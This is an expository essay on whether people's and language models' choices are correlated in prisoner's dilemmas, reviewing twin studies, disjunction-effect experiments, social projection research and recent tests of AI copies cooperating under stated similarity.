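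Differences between countries can also make choices look more closely linked than they are for the players. Suppose an observer studies equal numbers of pairs from Egypt and from a country where 92 per cent cooperate, and everyone chooses independently of their partner. Both players will make the same choice in about 72 per cent of the pairs. Δ is .43 for an observer who doesn't know which country a pair comes from, but zero for an Egyptian player who knows her own country's rate.

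### Philosophers and Newcomb's problem

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's 1969 remark that the people he asked about the problem "seem to divide almost evenly". They divided even though philosophers might be expected to reason more alike than the general public, since they have similar training and have read many of the same arguments.

Philosophers are still divided over Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that in 2020, 31 per cent of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking one box, 39 per cent favoured two boxes, and 31 per cent gave another answer, such as being undecided. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. Among those who chose one side, two philosophers picked at random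 would agree 51 per cent of the time.

Specialists agree more. In the post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 21 per cent of 48 decision theorists favoured one box and 73 per cent favoured two. Two people drawn at random from those who took a side would agree about 65 per cent of the time, but that alone doesn't show a link between their answers. If two colleagues do agree for a common reason, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have had the same teacher. Survey answers can't separate these explanations. They are also opinions about an imaginary case, and people may choose differently when real money is at stake.

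The division counts against the idea that two rational people who understand a problem will reach the same answer. Even if one side has made a mistake, as a defender of the symmetry argument can say, a player who knows only that her partner is an able and well-informed reasoner can't be sure that they will make the same choice.

### Twins who play each other

Identical twins are the nearest real equivalent of Ruth and her duplicate. They share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins are only as closely related as ordinary siblings. If shared genes lead people to choose alike, identical twins should make the same choice more often than fraternal twins.

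Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins, and more continuously from round to round.

This result is weaker evidence of a link than it may appear. As an invented example, if identical twins cooperated 80 per cent of the time, fraternal twins cooperated 60 per cent of the time, and every twin chose independently, the choices would match in 68 per cent of identical pairs and 52 per cent of fraternal pairs. Δ would be zero in both groups. The twins also played more than one round, so a correlation between their choices could result from one twin influencing the other.

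Twins may also cooperate because they are fond of each other. With Ruth's payoffs, a player who values each dollar her twin receives at more than 67 cents does better by cooperating, whatever her twin does. Two such players would both cooperate every time, and neither would need to treat her own choice as evidence of what her twin will do. Affection is a plausible explanation because identical twins tend to be closer than other siblings. Segal, McGuire and colleagues (2012), in *Fullerton Virtual Twin Study*, report that identical twins trusted each other more than other siblings did.

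An experiment with six-year-olds helps separate the effects of likeness and affection. *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) compared 139 identical pairs with 302 same-sex fraternal pairs as the children did a task first for their own benefit and then for their twin's. When working for their twin, identical and fraternal twins did not differ significantly in performance, although a difference would be expected if greater affection made identical twins more generous. Identical twins' results were more closely correlated than fraternal twins' when the children worked for themselves, but the correlations were similar when they worked for their twin.

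Children who shared more genes were therefore more alike in how much they worked for themselves, but not in how generous they were. The experiment doesn't settle what adults would do in a prisoner's dilemma, because none of the children had to choose between cooperating and defecting, and how much work a child does depends on skill and energy as well as on a decision.

### Twins who answer separately

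A better test of whether twins think alike is to ask them the same questions separately. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* (2008) did this with children aged 7 to 13. The sample had 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins", who are unrelated children of nearly the same age raised together in one family since infancy.

In one condition, the children answered for themselves. In the other, they answered as if they had discussed each question with their sibling and agreed on a response. Identical twins gave the most matching answers in both conditions, followed by fraternal twins and then virtual twins. In *Meeting of minds*, McGuire, Marelich and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with 43 identical and 34 fraternal pairs aged 12 to 59. Identical twins again matched more often than fraternal twins, and both kinds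 matched more often when they were trying to match.

The condition in which children answered for themselves is more useful because they had no reason to please or anticipate their siblings. Comparing the groups also reduces the problem with match rates, since a popular answer would raise the number of matches in every group. If each answer is about equally popular in all three groups, the extra matches among identical twins must come from something both twins in a pair share.

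Identical twins may give the same answers for reasons other than a shared way of reasoning, since they also have more of their lives in common. In the research that Segal and colleagues summarise, identical twins shared 82 per cent of their friends, compared with 67 per cent for same-sex fraternal twins and 62 per cent for same-sex virtual twins. Nearly half of the virtual twin pairs in the wider registry were a boy and a girl, which could lead them to answer many questions differently. A child answering for herself also doesn't face a conflict between her own interests and someone else's. The experiment is good evidence that closely similar people give more of the same answers, but we can't use it to set a value of Δ for cooperation.

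### How much of cooperation do genes explain?

Other twin studies usually estimate the heritability of people's choices in money games, which is the share of the differences between people that researchers attribute to genetic differences. They do this by comparing how similar identical twins are with how similar fraternal twins are. In a simple model, the correlation between identical twins raised together is the heritability plus a contribution from their shared upbringing, so heritability can be a rough guide to how much of Δ would come from shared genes.

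In two studies from 2008, Swedish and American twins played a trust game, in which one person chooses how much money to send to an anonymous partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount, and the partner chooses how much to return. The researchers attributed roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the differences between people in both decisions to genes. Because the twins chose amounts of money instead of cooperating or defecting, that share corresponds only loosely to a Δ of .1 to .2. A Δ of that size would be more than enough for Lewis's game, but it would be too small for Ruth's unless the twins' upbringing added a good deal to it.

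Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, asked twins how much they would contribute to a group if they didn't know what the others had given, and how much they would contribute if the others had given various amounts. Heritability was fairly low for each decision, though higher when the others had contributed a lot. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found virtually no genetic influence on trust in a twin sample of 1,012 people. These studies give little support to the idea that two people will make the same choice about cooperating because they have the same genes.

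Twin studies can detect only similarity beyond what everyone in the population shares. If some feature of human nature made all the twins in a sample cooperate, their choices would not vary, and heritability would be undefined. The studies therefore show how much similarity between twins helps predict their choices once the general rate of cooperation is known. Current evidence suggests that it helps only modestly.

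### The same person at two times

A person is probably more similar to herself a few months ago than to any stranger. If her own choices vary from one occasion to another, she has less reason to expect other people's choices to match hers closely.

*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) tested whether people in a panel representing the Norwegian population cooperated consistently in games about four months apart. Each person's stability score was 1 minus the difference between their average levels of cooperation at the two times. When the Norwegians were combined with an American sample, 70.8 per cent of people had high stability (scores above .67) and only 7.5 per cent had low stability (scores below .33).

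Like a match rate, this score can be high even when the choices are unrelated. If one person gives away 40 per cent of her money and a stranger gives away 60 per cent, their score is .8. It is more informative to compare how people who acted differently the first time behaved the second time. Norwegians who had given nothing in two earlier games cooperated at an average rate of about 30 per cent four months later, compared with about 60 per cent for those who had given everything. In the American sample, the corresponding figures were 21 per cent and about 60 per cent.

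Even between the most and least generous people, the gap was only about .3 in Norway and .4 in the United States. The Norwegian prisoner's dilemma paid 1,200, 800, 400 or 0 kroner, the same proportions as in the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An evidential decision theorist needs a Δ of .5 to cooperate in that game. Comparing the gaps with this threshold is rough, because the second measure averaged the prisoner's dilemma with a game about sharing money, and the first used a different pair of games.

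The choice of game matters a great deal. In the second round, the same Norwegians played the prisoner's dilemma and also decided how much money to share with a stranger, knowing that the least generous person in a group might be fined. The correlation between the two decisions was only .12. So someone who knows that a partner is extremely like her in general may still know little about how the partner will act in a particular game.

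Two people have also tested themselves informally with board games. One, a chess player, took 25 random positions from his online games of the previous month, leaving out those where the best move was obvious. He decided what he would play now, then looked up what he had played. He had expected to agree with himself about 80 per cent of the time, but did so in only 10 of the 25 positions, or 40 per cent. Some of his earlier moves did not occur to him this time. He thought the most likely explanation was the change in circumstances, such as the time of day and not being in a real game.

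In 2020, an Othello player revisited 144 positions from games they had played in 2015 and chose the same move in 57 per cent of them. In 76 per cent of the positions, the old move was among those the player now considered plausible. The player also calculated a score from −1 to 1 that gives more credit for a match when there are many legal moves and none when the move is forced. The score for the chosen moves was .41.

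We can't tell from these two results whether a person changes less in five years than in a month, because the games differ and the chess player left out the easy positions. Choosing among many legal moves leaves much more room for small changes of mind than choosing between two buttons. The chess test also used only 25 positions, so its result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 59 per cent.

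Neither player checked how often someone else of equal strength would have made the same choices. If another Othello player would also have chosen the 2015 move in 57 per cent of the positions, the agreement might show only that certain moves appeal to anyone at that level. A person's own past choice is special evidence about what she will do now only if she matches her former self more often than she matches other players of the same standard.

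## Do people use their own choice to predict what others will do?

A player who cooperates for evidential reasons must believe that her own choice helps predict the other player's. People who have never heard of decision theory might still think this way. Psychologists have looked for such thinking in both people's choices and their expectations of what others will choose.

### Acting for the sake of a good sign

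Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people will do something because it is a sign of good fortune, even if it does not cause that good fortune. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then put the arm back in. Some students heard that people with a long life expectancy can bear the cold better after exercise, and others heard that such people bear it less well. On the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was associated with a long life.

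Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't lengthen anyone's life, so these students were like someone who refuses gum to get good news about her genes. But the tickle defence applies here too. A student who knows she is holding out to seem healthy can explain her endurance without assuming she is healthy, so it reassures her only if she overlooks her motive.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) argue in *Self-deception requires vagueness* that people can deceive themselves only when the situation is imprecise. A person can see an act as something she made happen or as something she observed in herself, and she needs some leeway to pick the flattering view. They tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. In *Self-deception as self-signalling*, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) model self-deception by analogy with one person deceiving another, and contrast this with the "deflationary"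 view that it is only judgement biased by what a person wants to believe. On either view, the students weren't openly calculating the evidential value of their acts with full knowledge of their own motives.

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment is closer to Ruth's problem, because a student's own choice could be a sign of what other people would choose. They told each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under one theory, a student could imagine that her voting would induce like-minded people to vote too. Under the other, her vote was no sign of how the election would turn out. Her vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but students told the first theory were more likely to say they would vote.

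Saying that one would vote is easier than going to the polls. The first theory may also have made students feel more responsible, since it implied that people like them would decide the result. The experiment therefore fits the idea that people treat their own votes as evidence, but doesn't rule out a sense of duty. (Whether a correlation of this kind could justify voting is a separate question.)

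### Cooperating when the other player's choice is unknown

The best-known evidence from the prisoner's dilemma comes from Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Participants played a series of one-shot games, supposedly against a different student each time. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, the experimenters told players that they had been randomly picked for a "bonus group", whose members learned the opponent's choice before making their own.

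When players knew that their opponent had defected, they defected 97 per cent of the time. When they knew that their opponent had cooperated, they defected 84 per cent of the time. When they didn't know what their opponent had done, they defected only 63 per cent of the time.

Cooperation rates were 3 and 16 per cent in the two conditions where players knew the opponent's choice, and 37 per cent where they didn't. No average of 3 and 16 gives 37, so uncertainty about the opponent's choice can't by itself explain the higher rate. If we compare each player's choices across the three conditions, at least 18 per cent of the comparisons (37 − 16 − 3) must involve someone who cooperated without knowing the opponent's choice but defected in both conditions where they knew it.

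Shafir and Tversky saw this as a violation of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who prefers an option whether or not an event occurs should also prefer it without knowing whether the event occurs. They called the players' thinking "nonconsequential" because people who are uncertain often fail to consider what they would do in each possible case. They interpreted choices in Newcomb's problem the same way.

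An evidential decision theorist can give a more favorable account. Once a player knows her opponent's choice, her own choice is no longer evidence about it. The forecast has the same effect in Oesterheld's postal worker example. On this account, someone who would cooperate without knowing her opponent's choice should defect once she knows it, as some of these players did. Whether the players made a mistake depends on which theory is correct, and counting their choices can't settle that.

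Other researchers have repeated the experiment and found smaller effects. Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, list results from Rachel Croson, from Li and Taplin, from Busemeyer's team, and from Hristova and Grinberg. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, tested 72 students over 150 rounds each. The table shows how often players defected. The last column is the difference between the defection rate when players didn't know the opponent's choice and the rate when they knew he had cooperated.

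| Study | Other known to defect | Other known to cooperate | Other's choice unknown | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Croson (two games) | 67% | 32% | 30% | 2 |
| Li and Taplin (seven experiments) | 82% | 77% | 72% | 5 |
| Busemeyer's team | 91% | 84% | 66% | 18 |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 97% | 93% | 88% | 5 |
| Xin and colleagues | 80% | 70% | 64% | 6 |

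In all six studies, defection was least common when the other player's choice was unknown, so the direction of the effect seems fairly dependable. The effect is usually closer to 5 percentage points than to 21.

### Influence, evidence or confusion

The same pattern can appear where no evidential explanation is possible because a person's choice is not evidence about the outcome they don't know. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, then offered them a second, identical gamble. Moreira and Wichert report that 69 per cent accepted the second gamble after a win and 58 per cent after a loss, but only 37 per cent when they didn't know the result of the first.

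Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that people want a reason for what they choose. A winner can afford to play again and a loser wants her money back, but someone who doesn't know whether she has won or lost has neither reason. Likewise, a player in the prisoner's dilemma might defect to exploit a cooperator or to punish a defector, but have no clear reason to defect when she doesn't know which she faces. This explanation doesn't depend on a link between the players' choices. But the gambling result has been hard to repeat. In two later studies in Moreira and Wichert's list, the acceptance rates for the second gamble were 48 and 41 per cent when people didn't know the first result, compared with 47 and 45 per cent after a loss.

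Players may also act as if their choice could affect their opponent's, although they know that it can't. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking." *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma* (Morris, Sim and Girotto, 1998) reported evidence that some players cooperate because of an illusion of control, and Daley and Sadowski (2017) built a formal model of magical thinking in such games.

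Magical and evidential thinking lead to the same choice in most games, but they differ on whether it matters when the opponent chose. Someone who imagines she can influence her opponent should stop feeling that way if she hears he chose long ago. The timing makes no difference to an evidential reasoner, just as it doesn't matter to her that Newcomb's predictor has already filled the box.

Hristova and Grinberg (2010), in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, varied what people were told about when a computer opponent chose its moves. They told 33 participants that the computer was trying to maximise its own payoff and didn't know what they would choose. They told another 27 that it had also fixed all its moves before the session began. Some games had round payoffs, such as 100 and 90, and others had awkward ones, such as 106 and 94. The table shows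 how often people cooperated.

| | Move unknown | Known to cooperate | Known to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Awkward payoffs** | 27% | 11% | 12% |
| **Round payoffs** | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| **Awkward payoffs, moves fixed in advance** | 21% | 12% | 7% |
| **Round payoffs, moves fixed in advance** | 14% | 16% | 10% |

Cooperation with an unknown move was reliably higher than in both of the other columns only in the first row. Fixing the moves in advance reduced the gap between the first column and the higher of the other two by 6 points, and rounding the payoffs reduced it by 11. The first reduction supports magical thinking over evidential reasoning, though a 6-point difference between two small groups is weak evidence. The second suggests that some players cooperated because they hadn't worked out the game. Eye-movement recordings support this, since players spent longer looking at the unrounded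 payoffs. Players also ignored the irrelevant half of the payoff table once they knew the computer's move.

Similarity is a less natural reason to cooperate with a computer than with a person, and cooperation was rarer in the computer games than in the experiment by Xin and colleagues, who told players that each opponent was a person on the local network. Their players cooperated in 36 per cent of choices when the opponent was unknown. By the evidential formula, these players had less reason to cooperate, because their average payoffs required a match probability of about 80 per cent, compared with about 59 per cent in the computer games. A player would have to be very confident of being like an anonymous student to reach 80 per cent, so few of them can have cooperated because of a careful evidential calculation.

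Xin and colleagues also used reaction times to separate a player's initial leaning from the preference that builds up as she deliberates. The initial leaning towards cooperation was equally strong when the opponent's choice was unknown and when he had cooperated, but weaker when he had defected. The preference for defecting that built up during deliberation was weakest when his choice was unknown, and it contributed about twice as much as the initial leaning to the differences in defection. Evidential reasoning would weaken this preference, but so would being unsure what to think.

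Some psychologists have concluded that ordinary probability theory can't describe these choices, and have used mathematics from quantum theory instead. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, reply that the conflict depends on assuming that every uninformed player is certain what the opponent will do. Many players presumably have mixed expectations, and they may cooperate at a different rate from players who are certain. Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model that includes such players can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. This removes the conflict with probability theory, but a model that can fit any such rates can't explain why players with mixed expectations should cooperate more.

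### Expecting others to choose as one does

Social projection is the tendency to expect others to make the same choice as oneself. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House reported four studies in which people thought their own responses were relatively common. Participants also thought that responses different from their own revealed more about the responder's personality.

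Psychologists at first treated this as a bias, and many still do. *False Consensus Effect*, a recent textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines the effect as overestimating how much others share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviour. Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that one's own choice is legitimate evidence about others when one knows little else about them. With a uniform prior, as we saw, a cooperator should expect 67 per cent of others to cooperate and a defector 33 per cent.

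People can be wrong about a population without having reasoned badly. Suppose that 42 per cent of people cooperate, but cooperators guess that 55 per cent do and defectors guess 35 per cent. Both groups overestimate how many people make the same choice as they do. Yet their guesses differ by only 20 points, less than the 33-point gap that Dawes's reasoning would justify for people with no information beyond their own choice.

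Whether projection makes guesses more accurate depends on how evenly people are divided. If 80 per cent cooperate, someone who guesses 50 per cent is wrong by 30 points. People who project as Dawes recommends are wrong by 20 points on average, because most of them belong to the majority. If 42 per cent cooperate, a guess of 50 per cent is wrong by only 8 points, while projectors are wrong by about 15 on average. Someone who has no idea how people are divided does better on average by projecting.

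Projection becomes an error when people give their own choice more weight than their other information justifies. Krueger and Clement argued that people do this, and that projection only looks like sound statistical reasoning. In their first experiment, people estimated how much of the population would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory. The bias persisted in the groups that had learned about it beforehand, received feedback about how many people actually agreed, or both.

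Explaining the bias to people shouldn't stop them projecting altogether, because Dawes's argument still applies to any statement whose popularity they don't know. Feedback is a harder test, because their own answer should count for less as they learn more about others. If people project because they are preoccupied with themselves, they will keep giving their own answer too much weight even when they have better evidence.

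Dawes's argument is about what a player should expect others to do once she knows her own choice, so a causal decision theorist can accept all of it and still defect.

### Fischer's similarity experiments

Ilan Fischer, of the University of Haifa, has a theory of behaviour called "subjective expected relative similarity", which combines projection with the payoffs. It predicts that a player will cooperate when she thinks the probability of a match is above the game's similarity threshold, which depends on the payoffs as described earlier.

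In an experiment with 215 undergraduates, Fischer varied both the threshold and how similar the opponent seemed. Fischer's early experiments used cues such as similar personality traits and matching choices. The table shows the share of players who cooperated.

| Similarity threshold | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| .63 | 33% | 59% |
| .80 | 25% | 34% |

Greater similarity raised cooperation by 26 percentage points in the game with the lower threshold and by 9 points in the game with the higher one. In another comparison, similarity had a larger effect in the higher-threshold game, where cooperation rose from 40 to 70 per cent, than in the lower-threshold game, where it rose from 67 to 80 per cent. *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas* (2015) notes that the theory predicts an interaction between similarity and the threshold. The theory allows either pattern,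 because whether a cue moves a player's estimate of similarity across the threshold, and so changes behaviour, depends on where the estimate began. This makes the theory hard to refute without a separate measure of each player's estimate.

Fischer and Savranevski later let impressions of similarity form naturally. They seated 504 students in pairs, with a small curtain between the two, and showed them sequences of symbols. Each student guessed whether a basketball player's shots or a series of coin tosses had produced each sequence. The students kept their first six guesses hidden from each other and revealed the next six. They then went to separate cubicles and played one game for money. After choosing but before learning the result, they rated how closely the other person's thought processes resembled their own.

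In the prisoner's dilemma, 74 per cent of players cooperated when the threshold was .61, and 44 per cent when it was .83. Of the players who rated the other person in the upper half of the similarity scale, 65 per cent cooperated, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. Players also tended to rate the other person as more similar when the two had made more of the same guesses, with a correlation of .37.

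These results agree with the theory's general predictions, but they don't fit its formula if the marks are read as match probabilities. A match probability below one half is too low to justify cooperating in any prisoner's dilemma, yet nearly half of the players who marked below the middle of the scale cooperated. Fischer and Savranevski assume only that higher marks go with higher estimates of the match probability.

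The size of the reward for mutual cooperation could also explain the effect of the threshold. In the game with the lower threshold, mutual cooperation was worth about 12 points more than mutual defection, compared with about 4 in the other game. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) changed only the payoff for mutual cooperation across four one-shot games, and cooperation rose from 23 to 60 per cent. A larger reward makes cooperation more attractive to people who care about the joint result or want to repay kindness, whether or not they expect the other player to choose as they do.

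Similarity might also make players like each other, and affection can be reason enough to cooperate, as we saw with twins. Froehlich, Dorrough, Glöckner and Stürmer reported in 2021 that similarity predicts people's social preferences (how much they care about what others get) across nations. Xin and colleagues measured students' generosity more than a week before the game and found that the more generous ones defected less in all three conditions, even when they knew the opponent's choice and had nothing to predict.

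Other games can help separate liking from prediction. In a game where both players gain by making the same choice, liking the partner adds little reason to choose one option over another, but predicting the partner's choice is useful. Chierchia and Coricelli reported in 2015 that perceived similarity improves coordination in such games, so similarity probably affects what people expect. To find out how much of the effect in a prisoner's dilemma comes from liking, an experimenter could tell players what a similar or dissimilar partner had already chosen. If similarity still raised cooperation, the reason could not be a wish to match an unknown choice.

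### Which comes first, the expectation or the choice?

Fischer and Savranevski asked about similarity after the players had chosen. A player may have cooperated because she thought her partner was like her, or she may have cooperated for some other reason and then judged her partner to be similar. She may also have wanted to believe it, since a cooperator is likely to lose money if her partner is different.

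In the prisoner's dilemma it is hard to tell projection from justification, because both lead cooperators to expect cooperation. They lead to different expectations in the game of chicken, where each player does best to stand firm if the other yields and to yield if the other stands firm. A selfish player who has yielded can justify her choice by expecting the other to stand firm, but if she projects, she will expect the other to yield too.

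*Isn't everyone like me?* uses a contrast of this kind. Among participants who cared only about their own payoff, those who chose an option called A had beliefs that supported projection over justification. Another 13 per cent of participants were cooperative. Almost all of them also chose A and held similar beliefs, but their answers did not support either explanation, because a cooperative player could justify choosing A whatever she expected.

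Charness and colleagues asked people who had not played the game to guess how others had played. These people also expected more cooperation when mutual cooperation paid more. They had no choice of their own to justify, so at least some expectations come from looking at the game. But expecting most people to cooperate is different from expecting the other player to make the same choice as you, and it gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate.

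People who are not entirely selfish may respond differently. *Reciprocity, Trust, and the Sense of Control* argues that many participants treat the prisoner's dilemma as an "assurance game", in which they prefer to cooperate if their partner does. They may expect cooperation because they trust people in general or because they feel they can control their partner. Those who act on trust cooperate because they expect their partner to, which doesn't make their own choice evidence of what their partner will do. *Understanding cooperation in a single-trial Prisoner's Dilemma game* describes two experiments that measured reciprocity, perceived control and risk taking directly, instead of inferring them from whether people cooperated.

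In *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, Croson (1999) asked players to predict the other player's choice instead of telling them what it was. In the two games that Moreira and Wichert summarise, 68 per cent of those who predicted cooperation cooperated, compared with 33 per cent of those who predicted defection. Among players who made no prediction, 70 per cent cooperated. Making a prediction first seems to have made people defect more. They may have begun to treat the other player's choice as fixed, as Scott Buresh did in Hofstadter's experiment.

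The 35-point gap between Croson's two groups of predictors is a difference between different people, so it does not show that Δ is large. Those who cooperate may have had kinder friends and colleagues all their lives, and so expect more kindness from strangers. The gap would then appear even if each of them thought the stranger's choice had nothing to do with her own.

The way people interpret a situation can also shape their choice and what they expect others to choose. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports that people project their own choices onto others more when a question leaves more room for interpretation. People who made different choices had understood the options differently, and when the researchers led people to understand the options in the same way, those people tended to choose alike. Someone who sees a prisoner's dilemma as a joint venture rather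 than a contest may cooperate and expect cooperation without inferring anything from her own choice.

An experimenter could measure this more directly by asking each player, before she chooses, how likely the other player is to cooperate if she cooperates and how likely if she defects. The difference between her answers is her own Δ. The experimenter could then change what she knows about the other player, for instance by revealing how a hundred earlier participants chose, and see whether her Δ and her willingness to cooperate fall together. The questions might suggest a link she would not have thought of, so the experiment would also need a group that answers them only after choosing.

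## Do copies of the same AI model cooperate with one another?

Ruth's duplicate came from an imaginary machine, but exact copies of a language model are common. A language model is an AI system that generates text based on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and its prompt, which is the text it receives. Two copies can have identical weights and prompts. They can also end up dealing with each other, because many people choose the same few models to act for them in markets and negotiations.

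Whether copies cooperate depends mostly on the model and on how the prompt describes the other player. If the prompt gives no description, recent models almost always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If they are told that the other player reasons exactly as they do, most models in the largest test of this kind cooperate, but some still defect. A model's choice in a game can also differ from the one it describes as rational, and neither the choice nor the description shows whether two copies' choices are linked.

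### How random sampling limits the link

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies given the same prompt should write the same text if this randomness is switched off. Otherwise, they may diverge at some word and reason their way to different choices.

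Suppose a model cooperates with probability q when it gets a certain prompt. Each copy samples its choice separately, so for anyone who knows q, one copy's choice is no evidence about the other's, however often they match. An evidential decision theorist who knew her own q would therefore defect.

The copies' choices are linked only for someone who is unsure of the cooperation rate q, as with the coin from the bag. Suppose each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 points and a lone cooperator loses 1. Cooperating lowers a copy's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2, so the evidential recommendation is to cooperate only if Δ exceeds one half. By the earlier formula for an uncertain cooperation rate, whether it does depends on what the copy believes about q before it chooses.

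| Belief about q | Δ | Evidential recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The copy knows q exactly | 0 | Defect |
| Every value is equally likely | .33 | Defect |
| Values near 0 and 1 are likelier (the "Jeffreys prior") | .50 | Either |
| q is 0 or 1, with equal probability | 1 | Cooperate |

Functional decision theory need not depend on this uncertainty. If we treat q, the probability of cooperating, as the output of the copies' shared procedure, the theory recommends the q that would be best for both copies. In this game, each copy can expect q points, so the best value is 1. But if a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2, each copy can expect 9q − 8q² points. This is highest when q is 9/16, which gives each copy about 2.5 points, compared with 1 point if both always cooperate. Random sampling can therefore lead evidential and functional decision theory to recommend different choices, although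 they agree about exact copies that are certain to match.

A model probably can't find out its own q by introspection. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models from six developers, concludes that models describe their own behaviour only generically. A developer could still estimate q by running a prompt a thousand times and counting how often the model cooperated. If the developer told the model the result, the link would almost disappear, as it did for the players who heard the postal worker's forecast.

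In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents that planned ahead in simple social dilemmas consistently settled into stable cooperation. Their explanation centres on an agent that is unsure how its own decision-making works and predicts its own future actions along with everything else. If it infers that its partner behaves similarly, it can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will too. The theory shows how such cooperation could be stable. But the agents inferred similarity from records of past interactions, and an agent that has seen its partner cooperate may have reasons to cooperate other than similarity.

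### What models do when they hear that the other player is similar

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tests whether information about similarity changes this. The researchers told nine models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They also said that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points and that the other agent had the same information. Each model answered ten times at each level, in a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

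| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0 to 100%, becoming complete at a similarity of 60 to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

At a stated similarity of 100 per cent, six of the nine models cooperated fully. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other player did, so two players who reasoned alike would both defect. Binmore makes the same argument about rational twins. Copies of GPT-5.4 mini therefore make the same choice as reliably as copies of Gemini do, but they reach the worse outcome. Copies of GPT-4o may often make different choices, regardless of the similarity stated in the prompt.

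The models' written reasoning suggests why they cooperated, though it may not be what produced their choices. The researchers had another model look for 17 kinds of justification in it. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of answers. In the human experiments it was hard to tell whether affection or prediction led people to cooperate, whereas these models wrote as though they were cooperating for selfish reasons.

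Changing the payoffs provides better evidence, because it tests what the models do. Many of the models treat the percentage as the chance that the other player copies their choice, which makes cooperation the better choice above 50 per cent similarity. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 does not change this threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. When the researchers made a partner's cooperation more valuable, the threshold fell to between 10 and 20 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent. With more time to reason, Gemini's switch from defecting to cooperating also became sharper and occurred close to the calculated threshold.

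The models were much less consistent in a game with two other players instead of one. The threshold is still 50 per cent, because a player who cooperates loses half a point and gives each of the other two half a point. Yet Gemma cooperated only at a similarity of 100 per cent, and Claude never cooperated. The wording of the prompt also affected their choices. When it gave the percentage by which the players differed, instead of how similar they were, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero.

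Some models also responded to similarity scores that contained no information. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another test, the prompt said the score came from comparing the players' random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified such a score as meaningless, yet when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. A model's cooperation with a "similar" player is therefore poor evidence that their choices are linked.

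Models can also overestimate how similar they are. The researchers compared five models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and found that they often disagreed. When the models were told how often their answers had agreed, they almost always defected and earned an average of 1.02 points. Full cooperation would have earned 2. The researchers then had the models judge their similarity from each other's answers and explanations. These similarity scores were much higher, and the models that received them earned an average of 1.62 points. They did better with the inflated scores because their partners received inflated scores too.

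Whether a model cooperates seems to depend less on whether the other player is a copy of it than on whether it expects the other player to make the same choice. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. When the other player's choices were correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. An evidential decision theorist would recommend this, because a copy's identity matters to her only as evidence of what it will do.

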